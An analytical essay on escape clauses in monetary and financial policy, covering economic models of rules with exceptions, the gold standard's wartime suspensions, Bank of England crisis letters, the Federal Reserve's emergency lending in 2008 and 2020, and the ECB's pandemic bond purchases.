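In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) looked for the best arrangement when the central bank knows something about the economy that the public doesn't. They found that society can set a cap on inflation and let the bank do what it likes below the cap, regardless of the bank's past claims. The cap should be lower when the temptation to inflate is stronger. If the temptation is strong enough, the cap should bind all the time, which leaves the bank no discretion.

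A cap works because a bank that wants surprise inflation has a reason to exaggerate the case for high inflation, but no reason to invent a case for low inflation. The result requires that the bank's private information in one period doesn't help to predict its information in the next, and that the probabilities of the different states satisfy a technical condition. Athey and colleagues give examples in which the technical condition fails and the best arrangement depends on what the bank has claimed before.

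Their cap is for normal times. They set aside "opt out clauses for rare exotic events", saying that everyone agrees on the need for them. But a cap on its own does little in an emergency that calls for more inflation. In the worked example, the best cap is about 0.1. It lowers the expected loss from 2.6 to 2.2, almost entirely because the bank can now fight booms. The loss in a slump falls only from 25 under the rigid rule to about 24.

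*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds the missing exception. In its model, one party sets limits for another who is better informed but always wants to go too far, as when a government sets spending limits for a ministry. The party setting the limits can pay to verify the other's claims. If the cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The better-informed party may do anything below the limit without asking. If the limit is too tight for the circumstances, it can request an inspection, and if its claim is true, it may take whatever action the circumstances call for.

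Suppose the bank in the worked example faces a cap of zero but may exceed it in a slump that inspectors have confirmed. It can fight booms freely, because nobody needs to check a claim that calls for less inflation. The expected loss is 1.85 plus the loss from inspecting one year in twenty. This is better than the best cap alone if the harm an inspection does to society is less than about 7, a little over half the harm a slump does even when the bank responds to it.

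The result holds only if the limit-setter knows which way the other party is biased and an inspection reveals the truth. Inspections must also be cheap if the limit-setter can bind itself to decisions that will later look wasteful. Halac and Yared show that in this case, when inspections cost more, it may be better to require them only for intermediate actions and let the other party take both smaller and larger actions unchecked. If the limit-setter can't bind itself this way, the limit with an escape clause is best whatever inspections cost.

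Patrick Kehoe, one of the economists behind the inflation cap, suggested a simpler check in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*. The Fed would publish its targets and the reasoning behind them, and whenever it missed a target by more than a set amount, it would have to explain the miss to Congress in detail. Congress would still have to judge whether the explanation was true, which is hard if the evidence is the Fed's own forecast.

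A trigger that outsiders can check also protects against self-fulfilling expectations. If inspectors allow the clause only after a shock of size 4, the policymaker can't use it in an ordinary year however high wages have risen, so the public has no reason to expect its constant use. When Obstfeld assumed that a binding rule decided which shocks justified a devaluation, he found only one possible level of expected depreciation. The other outcomes appeared when the government could decide for itself.

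But the trigger has to be the shock itself, not the fall in output that follows. In an ordinary year with expected inflation of 1, output will fall to 1 below normal if the policymaker keeps the rule, only because people expected an escape. If the clause applied whenever output was that low, even honest inspectors would have to allow its use, and expectations alone could trigger it.

### The gold standard in wartime

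A rule with an escape clause does seem to have worked for much of the nineteenth century. Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. In 1792, for example, the United States set the dollar at 24.75 grains of gold, or $19.39 an ounce. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that Britain, the United States and France treated this promise as a rule with an exception for war. A government at war could stop paying out gold, print paper money and borrow, on the understanding that it would return to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment.

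Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and the United States stopped at the end of 1861, in the first year of its Civil War. Both resumed at the old price years after the fighting had ended, Britain in 1821 and the United States in 1879.

The government was tempted to inflate away its war debts. Lenders know this and pay less for its bonds. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a bond that will pay £100 in a year is worth about £95 to a lender who expects full repayment, but only about £76 to one who expects to lose a fifth of it to inflation. A government that people trusted to return to gold could therefore borrow more cheaply when it most needed money.

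Everyone could see whether the country was at war, so a government with an ordinary budget problem could not use the exception by claiming private knowledge of an emergency. Bordo and Kydland also think a practical rule should name only the most important exceptions, because a long list makes the rule harder to understand and leaves people unsure whether the government means to keep it.

The expected return to gold at the old rate countered the fear of devaluation. If paper money fell below its old value in gold, anyone who believed in the return could expect to profit by buying and holding it, and those purchases would support the currency during the suspension. Workers and lenders also had no reason to treat wartime inflation as permanent. They would have had good reason to if no return had been expected, much as in Obstfeld's bad outcomes.

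The promise to return was open to time inconsistency, since returning to the old price usually meant forcing prices down, which hurts borrowers and can raise unemployment. Bordo and Kydland count any delay beyond the normal period of adjustment as discretion, and they warn that people would remember it in the next war. The reluctance to switch that Haubrich and Ritter found may also keep a government off the rule after the shock has ended.

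The evidence is also limited to a few countries. An earlier version of the study, Bordo and Kydland's *The gold standard as a rule* (1990), found the commitment clearest in England and somewhat weaker in the United States, while other countries often treated the rule more as a desirable goal. The countries that kept the rule may have been those that already had the strongest reasons to care about their credit, so it is hard to know how much the form of the rule contributed.

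### The Bank Charter Act in 1847, 1857 and 1866

Britain made another kind of exception during banking panics. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million in notes backed by securities, and required it to back any notes beyond that with gold or silver. Parliament wanted to stop the Bank from creating too much money. But the Act contained no escape clause for a panic, when banks and merchants all want more notes at once.

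In October 1847, as credit grew scarce and the Bank's reserve of notes ran low, the prime minister and the chancellor of the exchequer wrote to the Bank, advising it to lend more freely but at an interest rate of at least 8 per cent. If this lending took it over the legal limit, they would ask Parliament to pass a law protecting it. They expected the Bank to bring its notes back within the limit as soon as it could. The panic eased within days, and the Bank did not go over the limit.

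The government sent similar letters in November 1857 and May 1866. The 1866 letter followed the failure of the bank Overend, Gurney and Company and set a minimum interest rate of 10 per cent. The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857, and Parliament then passed the promised law. Each time, the limit remained law and the Bank went back to observing it. The Bank kept paying gold for its notes throughout, so these suspensions lifted the limit on notes without suspending the gold standard.

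The letters worked in two of the three crises without anyone breaking the rule, because the rule had been adding to the panic. People rushed to get notes partly because they feared the Bank would hit its limit and have none left to lend. Once they knew it could issue more, they had less reason to rush. The expectation of an escape made it unnecessary, which is the opposite of what happens in Obstfeld's model.

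Several features kept the exception narrow. A run on the banks is easy to see, and the high interest rate meant that only people in real need would borrow. The decision belonged to the government, which answered to Parliament, rather than to the Bank. But the first letter wasn't strictly an escape clause, because nobody had written down its terms in advance. By 1866 bankers had two precedents. If they took more risks because they expected another letter, then the exception helped to cause the crises it was meant to end. The calm after each letter doesn't show whether this happened.

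### Can a clause rule out the bad outcomes?

Some economists think an escape clause can be designed to prevent a bad outcome just by existing, as the letters of 1847 and 1866 happened to do. In *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, Christiano and Takahashi (2019) study a central bank that follows a Taylor rule, raising interest rates by more than any rise in inflation. In their model, this rule allows one good outcome and many bad ones, including runaway inflation that continues because everybody expects it to.

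Under an emergency escape clause, the central bank drops the Taylor rule if inflation leaves a set range, and instead holds the growth of the money supply at a steady rate that brings inflation back into the range. A firm that expects every other firm to raise its prices sharply knows that high inflation will lead to high interest rates now and slower money growth later. Together these would cause a recession and reduce the firm's costs, so its best choice is to set a low price. Every firm reasons this way, so the high inflation never starts and the central bank never has to use the clause.

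Christiano and Takahashi explain the logic with a simpler example about taxes. A government needs revenue equal to 3/16 of what the economy could produce with no taxes. It can raise that amount with a tax rate of 1/4 if people work a lot, or 3/4 if they work little. If the government always sets whatever rate covers its spending, people who expect others to work little will expect high taxes and work little themselves. But if it promises to keep the rate at 1/4 and to cut spending when revenue falls short, nobody has a reason to work less, so revenue doesn't fall short.

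John Cochrane objected in 2011 that such clauses rule out bad outcomes only by threatening something impossible, which he called blowing up the economy. Christiano and Takahashi reply that his conclusion depends on assuming that output is fixed. If output can fall, the central bank can carry out its threat by causing a recession, though that would be unpleasant.

They also criticise an earlier proposal by Andrew Atkeson and others to use the clause whenever inflation differs at all from its target. If a few firms made tiny mistakes when setting prices, inflation would miss the target and the central bank would change its whole policy by accident. A trigger therefore needs a margin wide enough to allow for ordinary errors.

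These results are consistent with Obstfeld's because the two clauses do opposite things. When people expect inflation, Obstfeld's government gives them inflation, since that is the easiest way to protect jobs, while Christiano and Takahashi's central bank causes a recession. Christiano and Takahashi also assume that the government has committed itself to the clause, whereas Obstfeld's government decides each time whether to use it.

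That commitment is the weak point of the more hopeful view. A promise not to give in to expected inflation has the same time inconsistency as the original rule, and people will believe it only if policymakers would lose more than they gained by giving in. In the worked example, the penalty of 3 is large enough to make the promise believable, but the penalty of 1 is not.

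## How did the Federal Reserve use its emergency lending power in 2008, and what did Congress change?

The Federal Reserve entered the 2008 crisis with an escape clause already in its statute, whereas the British government had to improvise its letters to the Bank of England. The Fed ordinarily lends only to banks and other deposit-taking institutions, and the law limits what collateral it may accept and how long it may lend. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lifts most of those limits in an emergency.

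The ordinary rule has the same weakness as the promise to build no dams on the flood plain. A government wants investment firms to believe that nobody will rescue them, so that they borrow carefully. But once a large firm is about to fail and may cause others to fail, a rescue looks better to the government than a collapse.

### Section 13(3) as it stood in 2008

Congress added the section in 1932. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, the Fed made 123 loans to ordinary businesses over the next four years, totaling $1.5 million, and then lent nothing to non-banks under the section until 2008.

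The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, reproduced the 2008 wording of the emergency lending power in its *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011). Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent", and at least five members of the Fed's seven-seat Board of Governors had to vote for the loan. A regional Reserve Bank then made the loan, after obtaining evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. The loan also had to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve bank", which usually means the borrower pledges assets the lender can sell if it isn't repaid.

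The law didn't define an unusual and exigent circumstance, adequate credit or satisfactory security. One Fed official told GAO that the security could be anything with value. Congress had loosened the security condition in 1991 by dropping a requirement that emergency collateral be of the kind banks could pledge for ordinary loans. The change's sponsor wanted the Fed to be able to lend to securities firms in a crash like that of 1987.

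Every condition except the vote therefore depended on the Fed's judgement. The section also allowed the Fed to lend but did not require it to.

### Bear Stearns

The Fed first invoked the section on 11 March 2008, when it offered to lend up to $200 billion of Treasury securities to primary dealers, the large securities firms that trade directly with it. The dealers could pledge mortgage-backed securities that other lenders had become reluctant to accept.

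Two days later Bear Stearns, one of the largest dealers, told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it would probably file for bankruptcy the next day. Bear Stearns relied on very short-term borrowing, and its lenders had stopped renewing their loans even against good collateral. On Friday 14 March the Board approved a loan of $12.9 billion against $13.8 billion of the firm's assets, according to GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Strengthen Policies and Processes for Managing Emergency Assistance* (2011). The firm repaid the loan on Monday with almost $4 million in interest.

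Only four governors voted for that loan. The Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Board of Governors* lists the fifth, Governor Mishkin, as absent. The voting requirement is the one condition that anybody could check by counting, but it has its own escape clause for absences. The U.S. Code lets the available members act if there are at least two of them and they are unanimous.

The Friday loan gave Bear Stearns a weekend to find a buyer. JPMorgan Chase was the only firm willing to take on Bear Stearns's short-term debts, but its chief executive told the New York Fed that it would not do so unless someone took certain mortgage assets off Bear Stearns's books. On Sunday the Board agreed to lend up to $30 billion against those assets. Under the final terms, agreed on 24 March, the New York Fed created a company called Maiden Lane, which bought the assets with $28.8 billion lent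 by the New York Fed and $1.15 billion lent by JPMorgan. JPMorgan's loan would absorb the first losses.

Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to make loans but not to buy a failing firm's mortgages. The Fed kept to the wording by lending to a company it controlled, which bought the mortgages. If losses on the assets had exceeded JPMorgan's share, the Fed would have borne the rest.

### The refusal to rescue Lehman Brothers

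Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, ran out of cash in the week of 8 September 2008. That weekend, officials nearly arranged a sale to the British bank Barclays. The deal collapsed on Sunday because British regulators wanted Barclays's shareholders to vote first, which would have taken a month or two.

Since March, the Fed had offered overnight cash loans to primary dealers such as Lehman through the Primary Dealer Credit Facility. That same Sunday, the Board widened the collateral it would accept to include shares and low-rated debt. According to Federal Reserve minutes, staff had proposed this in case the assets of a "major financial institution" had to be unwound.

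But the Fed limited Lehman's use of the programme. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, reports that the Fed barred the firm's London subsidiary from borrowing and allowed the New York subsidiary to pledge only assets that had been on its books on Friday. A week later, the Fed gave the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch the access it had denied to Lehman's. Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning. The Fed kept lending between $20 billion and $28 billion to the New York subsidiary until Thursday, when Barclays bought most of it.

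The Fed had stretched its lending power to help Bear Stearns, but it gave Lehman alone narrower access to an existing programme. Officials later said the law had left them no choice. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that a rescue would have meant "breaking the law". He argued that Lehman's collateral fell well short of the loan it needed and that the Fed could not lend without security.

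Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this explanation is wrong about both what the law allowed and why officials acted as they did. On realistic valuations, Lehman had assets and debts of about $570 billion each. But $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so if every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged assets worth $570 billion. Ball estimates that Lehman actually needed about $88 billion to keep operating for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets acceptable as collateral under the dealer programme.

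Under the first calculation, Lehman would have fallen short if the Fed had lent less than 80 cents per dollar of assets, and lenders normally lend less than collateral is worth. Under the second, 68 cents would have been enough, but that figure depends on an estimate of the firm's cash needs that Ball himself calls speculative. Other institutions thought that Lehman had overvalued its property and private equity by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Solvency would matter to any lender, but the law in 2008 did not require a borrower to be solvent.

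Ball's evidence about motives is stronger. Officials discussed ways of helping Lehman for months before its bankruptcy, but he found little in the record about its collateral and nothing about legal limits under section 13(3). Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to take precautions, and did not mention the law. He first gave the legal explanation on 7 October, and later said he regretted not having been more straightforward in September. When the commission asked him for the size of the shortfall in dollars, he didn't give a figure. The New York Fed's general counsel testified that a loan to the parent company "was never seriously considered".

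Missing paperwork doesn't prove that nobody considered Lehman's collateral. When GAO examined the rescue of the insurer AIG, it found no document recording the New York Fed's judgement that its first loan was adequately secured, yet the Fed had made that loan. Officials' failure to produce a figure for Lehman afterwards, when they had every reason to, is harder to explain.

Ball concludes that Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, made the decision not to rescue Lehman, although the law gave him no say in it. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns and the government's takeover of two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he ruled out helping Lehman, saying "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Officials also underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. If Ball is right, political backlash against the first rescue helped deter a second one in a worse emergency, which is the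 danger Obstfeld warned of when the cost of invoking an escape clause is too high.

### AIG

The Board approved a loan of up to $85 billion to AIG on 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. AIG had sold insurance-like guarantees on bonds backed largely by mortgages. As those bonds lost value and rating agencies downgraded the company, the banks that had bought the guarantees demanded more and more cash. The Fed did not supervise AIG, which was mainly an insurer, but feared that its collapse would spread through the financial system.

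The Fed stretched the collateral condition furthest with AIG. The company pledged its own general assets and those of its main unregulated subsidiaries, including insurance-company shares that had no market price. Ball argues that this collateral may have been worth less than the loan, and that the Fed therefore took a bigger risk with AIG than it would have taken with Lehman. The Fed charged a high interest rate, 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which large banks lent to one another, but later eased the terms because they were weakening the company.

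In November the Fed created two more companies on the Maiden Lane model. One bought the bonds that AIG had guaranteed, from the banks that held the guarantees. The Board had expected the New York Fed to negotiate discounts, but the New York Fed settled with the banks at the bonds' full face value. It then urged AIG to leave the banks' names and the deals' details out of its public filings, and the complete list came out only in January 2010. Together the Fed and the Treasury authorised up to $182.3 billion for AIG.

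Fed officials told GAO that emergency loans are by nature made quickly and that everyone involved had understood the evidence at the time. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no way to check the Fed's judgement later.

### Lending to whole markets

Most of the emergency money went to programmes open to any firm of a given type. Total credit under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The table shows the peak for each programme, using figures from the Congressional Research Service.

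| Programme | Announced | Peak | What the Fed did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | 11 March 2008 | $236 billion | Lent Treasury securities to primary dealers |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | 16 March 2008 | $147 billion (GAO gives $130 billion) | Lent cash overnight to primary dealers |
| Money market fund facility | 19 September 2008 | $152 billion | Lent to banks that bought short-term debt from the funds |
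| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | 7 October 2008 | $348 billion | Bought companies' short-term debt |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | 25 November 2008 | $48 billion | Lent to investors who bought securities backed by car, student and other loans |

The largest programme was also the hardest to justify under the statute. The Fed again lent to a company it had set up, which bought short-term corporate debt, some of it unsecured. Issuers of unsecured debt paid a fee that served as insurance against default.

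The programmes also lasted longer than the Fed first announced. In July 2008 it said the dealer facility would end in January 2009. It later moved the date to April and then to October, and closed the facility in February 2010, well after borrowing had dwindled. The Fed also promised to share losses on about $306 billion of Citigroup's assets and prepared a similar promise for Bank of America, but it never had to lend under either.

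### A trigger that its user judges

Hardly anyone disputes that circumstances in the autumn of 2008 were "unusual and exigent," so that requirement did not help determine which firms the Fed should help. That depended on the collateral condition, which the Fed treated, within two days, as preventing a rescue of Lehman but not of AIG.

In Canzoneri's model, the central bank could excuse a missed target by citing a forecast that nobody else could check. The Fed was in a similar position in 2008, except that the emergency was public and the private information was the valuation of the borrower's assets. Because loans had to be secured "to the satisfaction of" the lender, the Fed itself decided whether a loan met the test. It could lend with little risk of breaking the law, and it could always refuse by saying that the law prevented it from lending.

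This also made the Fed hard to predict. Some observers think Lehman's failure did so much damage partly because investors had expected the same help Bear Stearns received, and panicked when it didn't come. Inspectors of the kind Halac and Yared describe might have helped just by requiring the Fed to write down a valuation before it decided.

### What repayment does and does not settle

According to the Congressional Research Service, borrowers repaid all of the Fed's emergency loans with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG.

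This is good evidence against the charge that the Fed threw public money away, but weaker evidence that each loan was prudent when the Fed made it. Ball notes that the Fed might have lost heavily on Bear Stearns's assets if markets had not recovered so strongly in 2009. The Fed's lending as a whole also helped produce the recovery that made the individual loans safe.

Repayment has even less bearing on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. If a rescue leads firms to depend on short-term borrowing, the harm comes in the next crisis and doesn't appear in the accounts of this one. In the worked example, that dependence would raise the probability of an extreme year, which the models treat as fixed.

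The size of that effect is uncertain. Before 2008 the Fed had never used section 13(3) to rescue an investment bank, so firms had little reason to expect it. They now have several precedents. Bernanke replied that nobody shuts down the fire department to encourage fire safety, and that a tougher fire code is the better course. But the Fed had no equivalent rules for most of these borrowers, because it supervised banks and not investment firms or insurers.

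### The Dodd-Frank Act and the 2015 rule

Congress amended section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the crisis. Congress wanted to stop the Fed from rescuing single firms but still let it support whole markets. The act required the Fed to write detailed rules, which the Board approved on 30 November 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Annual Report 2015*.

| | Early 2008 | After the act and the 2015 rule |
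|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | The same words, but the Fed must describe the circumstances within seven days |
| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Participants in a broad programme with at least five eligible borrowers |
| Insolvent firms | Not excluded | Excluded, along with firms that have fallen behind on their debts in the past 90 days |
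| Security | Whatever satisfied the Reserve Bank | Enough to protect taxpayers from losses |
| Approval | Five governors | Five governors and, in advance, the Treasury secretary |
| Duration | No fixed limit | One year, unless five governors and the Treasury secretary extend it |
| Reports | None required by the section | Details to Congress within seven days and every 30 days after that, with borrowers' names made public later |

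Congress left the trigger for emergency lending as vague as before but tightened nearly all the other rules. That was sensible if the problem in 2008 was whom the Fed helped and on what terms, rather than whether there was an emergency.

Some of the strictest limits come from the Fed's rule, not the statute. The Fed's first draft, published for comment in December 2013, drew complaints that it defined almost nothing. The Federal Reserve (2015) told one critic in a letter that it had changed five key aspects of the draft in response. The minimum of five borrowers, the 90-day test, and a ban on lending to a healthy firm to save a failing one all date from this stage. The Fed had made that kind of loan when JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns. Because these limits are regulations, the Fed could later loosen them without a new act of Congress.

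Under the new terms, the Fed could not have made its loans to Bear Stearns or AIG. It could still have opened the programmes for dealers and for commercial paper, with the Treasury's consent. Lending to Lehman would have been harder to justify than it was in 2008, because the Fed may no longer use even a broad programme to help a firm avoid bankruptcy.

### Could the limits make the next rescue too slow?

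Bear Stearns warned the New York Fed late on a Thursday and received its loan on Friday. If a single large firm failed that quickly today, the Fed would have to design a programme for at least five borrowers, confirm that they were solvent and get the Treasury secretary's approval before lending. It could not aim the programme at the firm in trouble. Disclosure could add further delay, because firms that know they will be named may put off borrowing for fear that creditors will see it as a sign of weakness.

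Defenders of the act answer that the Fed no longer needs to save single firms, because Congress also created an orderly procedure for winding down large financial companies. Bernanke agreed, and said it was appropriate for the Fed to lose the power to lend to individual firms. This argument depends on the new procedure working. If investors doubted that it would work and began to run from similar firms, the Fed could lend to those firms but could not stop the first failure.

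The argument about speed has mostly concerned proposals to restrict the power further. The House of Representatives passed such bills in two successive Congresses, and Jeb Hensarling, who chaired its financial services committee, said that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to rein in the Fed. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, replied that one of the bills would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. Jerome Powell, then a governor, thought the 2010 limits struck a reasonable balance but opposed adding to them, because nobody can predict where the next threat will emerge.

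Treasury approval can come quickly when the Treasury and the Fed agree, and the Treasury secretary supported every use of the Fed's emergency lending power in 2008. In March 2020 the Fed opened six market-wide programmes, each with the secretary's approval. This suggests that the approval requirement need not delay broad programmes, but no large firm was on the verge of collapse that month, so it didn't show whether approval would come fast enough if one were failing over a weekend.

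## Which central bank rules were bent in 2020, and were they restored?

When the pandemic closed much of the world economy in March 2020, the Fed again used its emergency power to lend outside the banking system. The Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro area, also relaxed limits they had written themselves. These measures were exceptions. In August the Fed also made an amendment, rewriting the published strategy behind its inflation target.

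Neither bank suspended its inflation target, so these cases only partly match the theoretical models, in which an escape clause lets the policymaker drop the rule that holds inflation down. The rules bent in 2020 covered whom a central bank could lend to, which bonds it could buy and how much capital commercial banks needed. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how workers bargain when a government may abandon its promise on inflation. We can learn more about whether the exception ends when the emergency does, as the models assume. In the worked example, every emergency lasts exactly one year.

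### The Fed's emergency lending

The Fed revived four of its 2008 programmes and added others that bought corporate bonds, mid-sized firms' loans and the debts of states and cities. It supported a much wider range of borrowers than in 2008, but the amounts were smaller. *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* (Labonte, 2021) puts the peak of emergency credit at $197 billion, in April 2020, compared with $710 billion in the earlier crisis.

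Congress also gave the Fed much more support this time, providing at least $454 billion in the CARES Act of March 2020 for the Treasury to invest in the Fed's programmes. The Fed again lent to companies it had set up on the Maiden Lane model. Labonte notes that the Dodd-Frank Act had neither authorised nor prohibited this device. The Treasury bought stakes in these companies so that it would absorb losses before the Fed did. It pledged $195 billion this way, enough for the Fed to announce $1.95 trillion of lending.

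The Fed used only about 2 per cent of the announced capacity, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026) and Labonte's figures for each programme's size.

| Programme backed by the CARES Act | Announced capacity | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (two facilities) | $750 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Main Street loans to small and mid-sized firms and non-profits | $600 billion | $16.6 billion |
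| State and city debt | $500 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Securities backed by consumer and business loans | $100 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total | $1,950 billion | $41 billion |

For corporate bonds, the low figure may be a sign of success. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020) reported that companies issued nearly twice as many bonds between March and September 2020 as in the same months of 2019. The facility for buying new bonds directly from companies never made a purchase. Investors who knew that the Fed was ready to buy had less reason to sell, much as the government's letter of 1847 calmed the rush for banknotes. But the Fed was also buying government and mortgage bonds, adding about $1.2 trillion to its holdings in April alone, so it's hard to say how much of the recovery came from the emergency programmes.

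That explanation fits the other programmes less well. Small businesses and local governments were still in financial trouble in late 2020, and their representatives told GAO that the terms discouraged some borrowers. The programme for state and city debt bought four bonds, all from Illinois and New York's transport authority.

### The dispute over closing the programmes

On 19 November 2020, as the pandemic worsened, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin asked the Fed to extend four emergency programmes by 90 days, let those backed by the CARES Act close at the end of the year, and return the unused money. In the U.S. Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities Authorized* (2020), he argued that Congress had meant the lending to stop on 31 December and could now spend $455 billion on something else.

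The Fed had said it would prefer to keep all the programmes, according to Axios' *Emergency Fed lending programs to expire under Mnuchin* (2020). But the next day, in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities* (2020), Fed chair Powell agreed to return the money and noted that the Treasury had other funds to support emergency lending if the Fed needed them.

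Mnuchin's reading of the law was probably wrong. Sykes (2020), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in *Section 4029 of the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act* that the deadline applied only to new Treasury investments. The Fed's companies could have kept lending the money they already had if Mnuchin had agreed to extend them. Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities* likewise called the withdrawal a decision for which Mnuchin was "solely responsible".

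But Mnuchin could close the programmes without the CARES Act by refusing to extend them, because the Fed's 2015 rule required his agreement to any extension. The Fed had originally set the programmes to expire around the end of September and had already extended them once.

Congress then made the closure harder to reverse. In December it passed a law that took back $429 billion and barred the Fed from reopening the programmes for corporate bonds, state and city debt, and Main Street loans. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a senator listed the law's aims, including "forbidding clones" that would get around the ban. Without the law, the next Treasury secretary, who took office in January, could have reversed Mnuchin's decision.

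This was close to an override, but in the opposite direction from the one in Lohmann's model, because Mnuchin stopped a central bank that wanted to keep its emergency programmes open. His choice of programmes was also odd if the aim was to close unneeded ones, because Labonte found that lending was still rising in the programmes Mnuchin closed and falling in those he extended.

Closing the Fed's emergency lending facilities early seems to have done little visible harm, since no new panic followed. But vaccines were arriving by then, and the Fed was still buying government bonds under its ordinary powers, so the closure was a weak test of whether the Treasury's veto could end an exception too soon.

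The Fed also remained involved after new lending ended. Main Street loans ran for five years, and the programme still held $672 million of them in January 2026. GAO found that borrowers had fully repaid 70 per cent of the 1,830 loans and that about 17 per cent had caused losses. The programme had written off $1.3 billion and sold other loans back to the originating banks at about half the amount owed. By contrast, borrowers repaid every emergency loan from 2008 with interest.

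### The leverage-ratio relief

The rule that the Fed restored most cleanly was the supplementary leverage ratio, which it applies to large American banks. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, with everything the bank owns, however safe.

In spring 2020 customers moved cash into their accounts, and banks held much of it as deposits at the Fed. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of capital and $1 trillion of assets, so its capital is 5 per cent of its assets. If it takes in another $100 billion and leaves it all at the Fed, the ratio falls to about 4.5 per cent, even though the new assets carry almost no risk. A bank near the minimum ratio might refuse deposits or stop buying government bonds just when other investors were selling them.

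On 1 April 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that bank holding companies could leave government bonds and deposits at the Fed out of their supplementary leverage ratio calculation until 31 March 2021. Regulators offered similar relief to the banks themselves in May. Banks lobbied to keep the relief, but the Federal Reserve let it expire on the original date (Federal Reserve, 2021).

The Fed also said that it would soon ask for comments on changing the rule. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Allow Temporary SLR Change to Expire* (2021), its reserves and the supply of government bonds had grown so much that the old design might no longer work well. In November 2025 regulators permanently eased the requirement for the largest banks, although they didn't bring back the 2020 exclusion, which had expired on time. The change may have been sensible, since an emergency can expose a real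 fault in a rule, but it shows that the old rule may not last even when an exception ends on schedule.

### The ECB's pandemic purchases

The ECB relaxed limits that it had adopted partly for legal reasons. The EU treaties forbid it to finance governments, so it buys their bonds only from investors. Under its ordinary government bond programme, which began in 2015, *Article 5 Purchase limits* generally capped its holdings at 33 per cent of any one bond issue. This kept the ECB from gaining enough votes to block a restructuring of a government's debt. To avoid favouring governments in trouble, it also divided its purchases among countries according to their shares in its capital, which reflect population and economic output.

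In March 2020 investors sold the bonds of weaker euro-area governments. On 18 March the ECB announced a pandemic emergency purchase programme of €750 billion. *Decision (EU) 2020/440 of the European Central Bank of 24 March 2020* (2020) kept the 33 per cent limit for the ordinary programme but did not count pandemic purchases towards it. Country shares became a guide that the ECB could depart from at any time. It could also buy Greek government bonds, whose credit rating was too low for the ordinary programme, and bonds with as little as 70 days left to run.

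The ECB raised the programme's ceiling twice, to €1,850 billion, and had bought €1,718 billion of securities by March 2022. Unlike the Fed's emergency programmes, the ECB's was heavily used. Governments and other public bodies had issued 97 per cent of the securities it bought.

*The pandemic emergency purchase programme* (Böninghausen, Fernández Brennan and colleagues, 2022) found that the ECB departed most from the country shares at the start, between March and June 2020, and less as markets calmed. Its authors argue that the option to depart remained useful even when the ECB followed the shares, because investors knew it could step in. This is plausible and fits Lohmann's point that an unused power can still have an effect. But Böninghausen and colleagues wrote their review for the ECB, and nobody can observe how investors would have behaved without the option.

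The ECB declared the emergency, loosened its own limits and decided when to tighten them again. No outside body had to agree that there was an emergency, and only the courts could object.

### What the courts asked the ECB to justify

In 2012, during the euro-area debt crisis, the ECB announced a plan to buy the bonds of troubled governments that agreed to reforms. The EU's Court of Justice considered the plan in its 2015 *Gauweiler* judgment. The ECB never bought any bonds under the plan, according to the Court's *Opinion of Advocate General* in a later case. The plan is a real example of what Christiano and Takahashi hoped for, an emergency promise that calms markets without anyone having to carry it out.

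The court upheld the plan but expected the ECB to explain why the purchases served monetary policy. The ECB also had to prevent investors from treating it as a guaranteed buyer of new government debt. The safeguards included waiting for a period after a government sold a bond before buying it, and not announcing purchases in advance.

The *Weiss* judgment of December 2018 concerned the ECB's ordinary bond programme, which had bought more than €1.5 trillion of bonds by May 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds on secondary* (2018) describes a lenient test. The court asked whether the ECB had made a "manifest error of assessment" or gone manifestly further than it needed to, and found that it had done neither. It gave several reasons why the programme did not finance governments, including the limits on purchases of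 each bond issue and the country shares.

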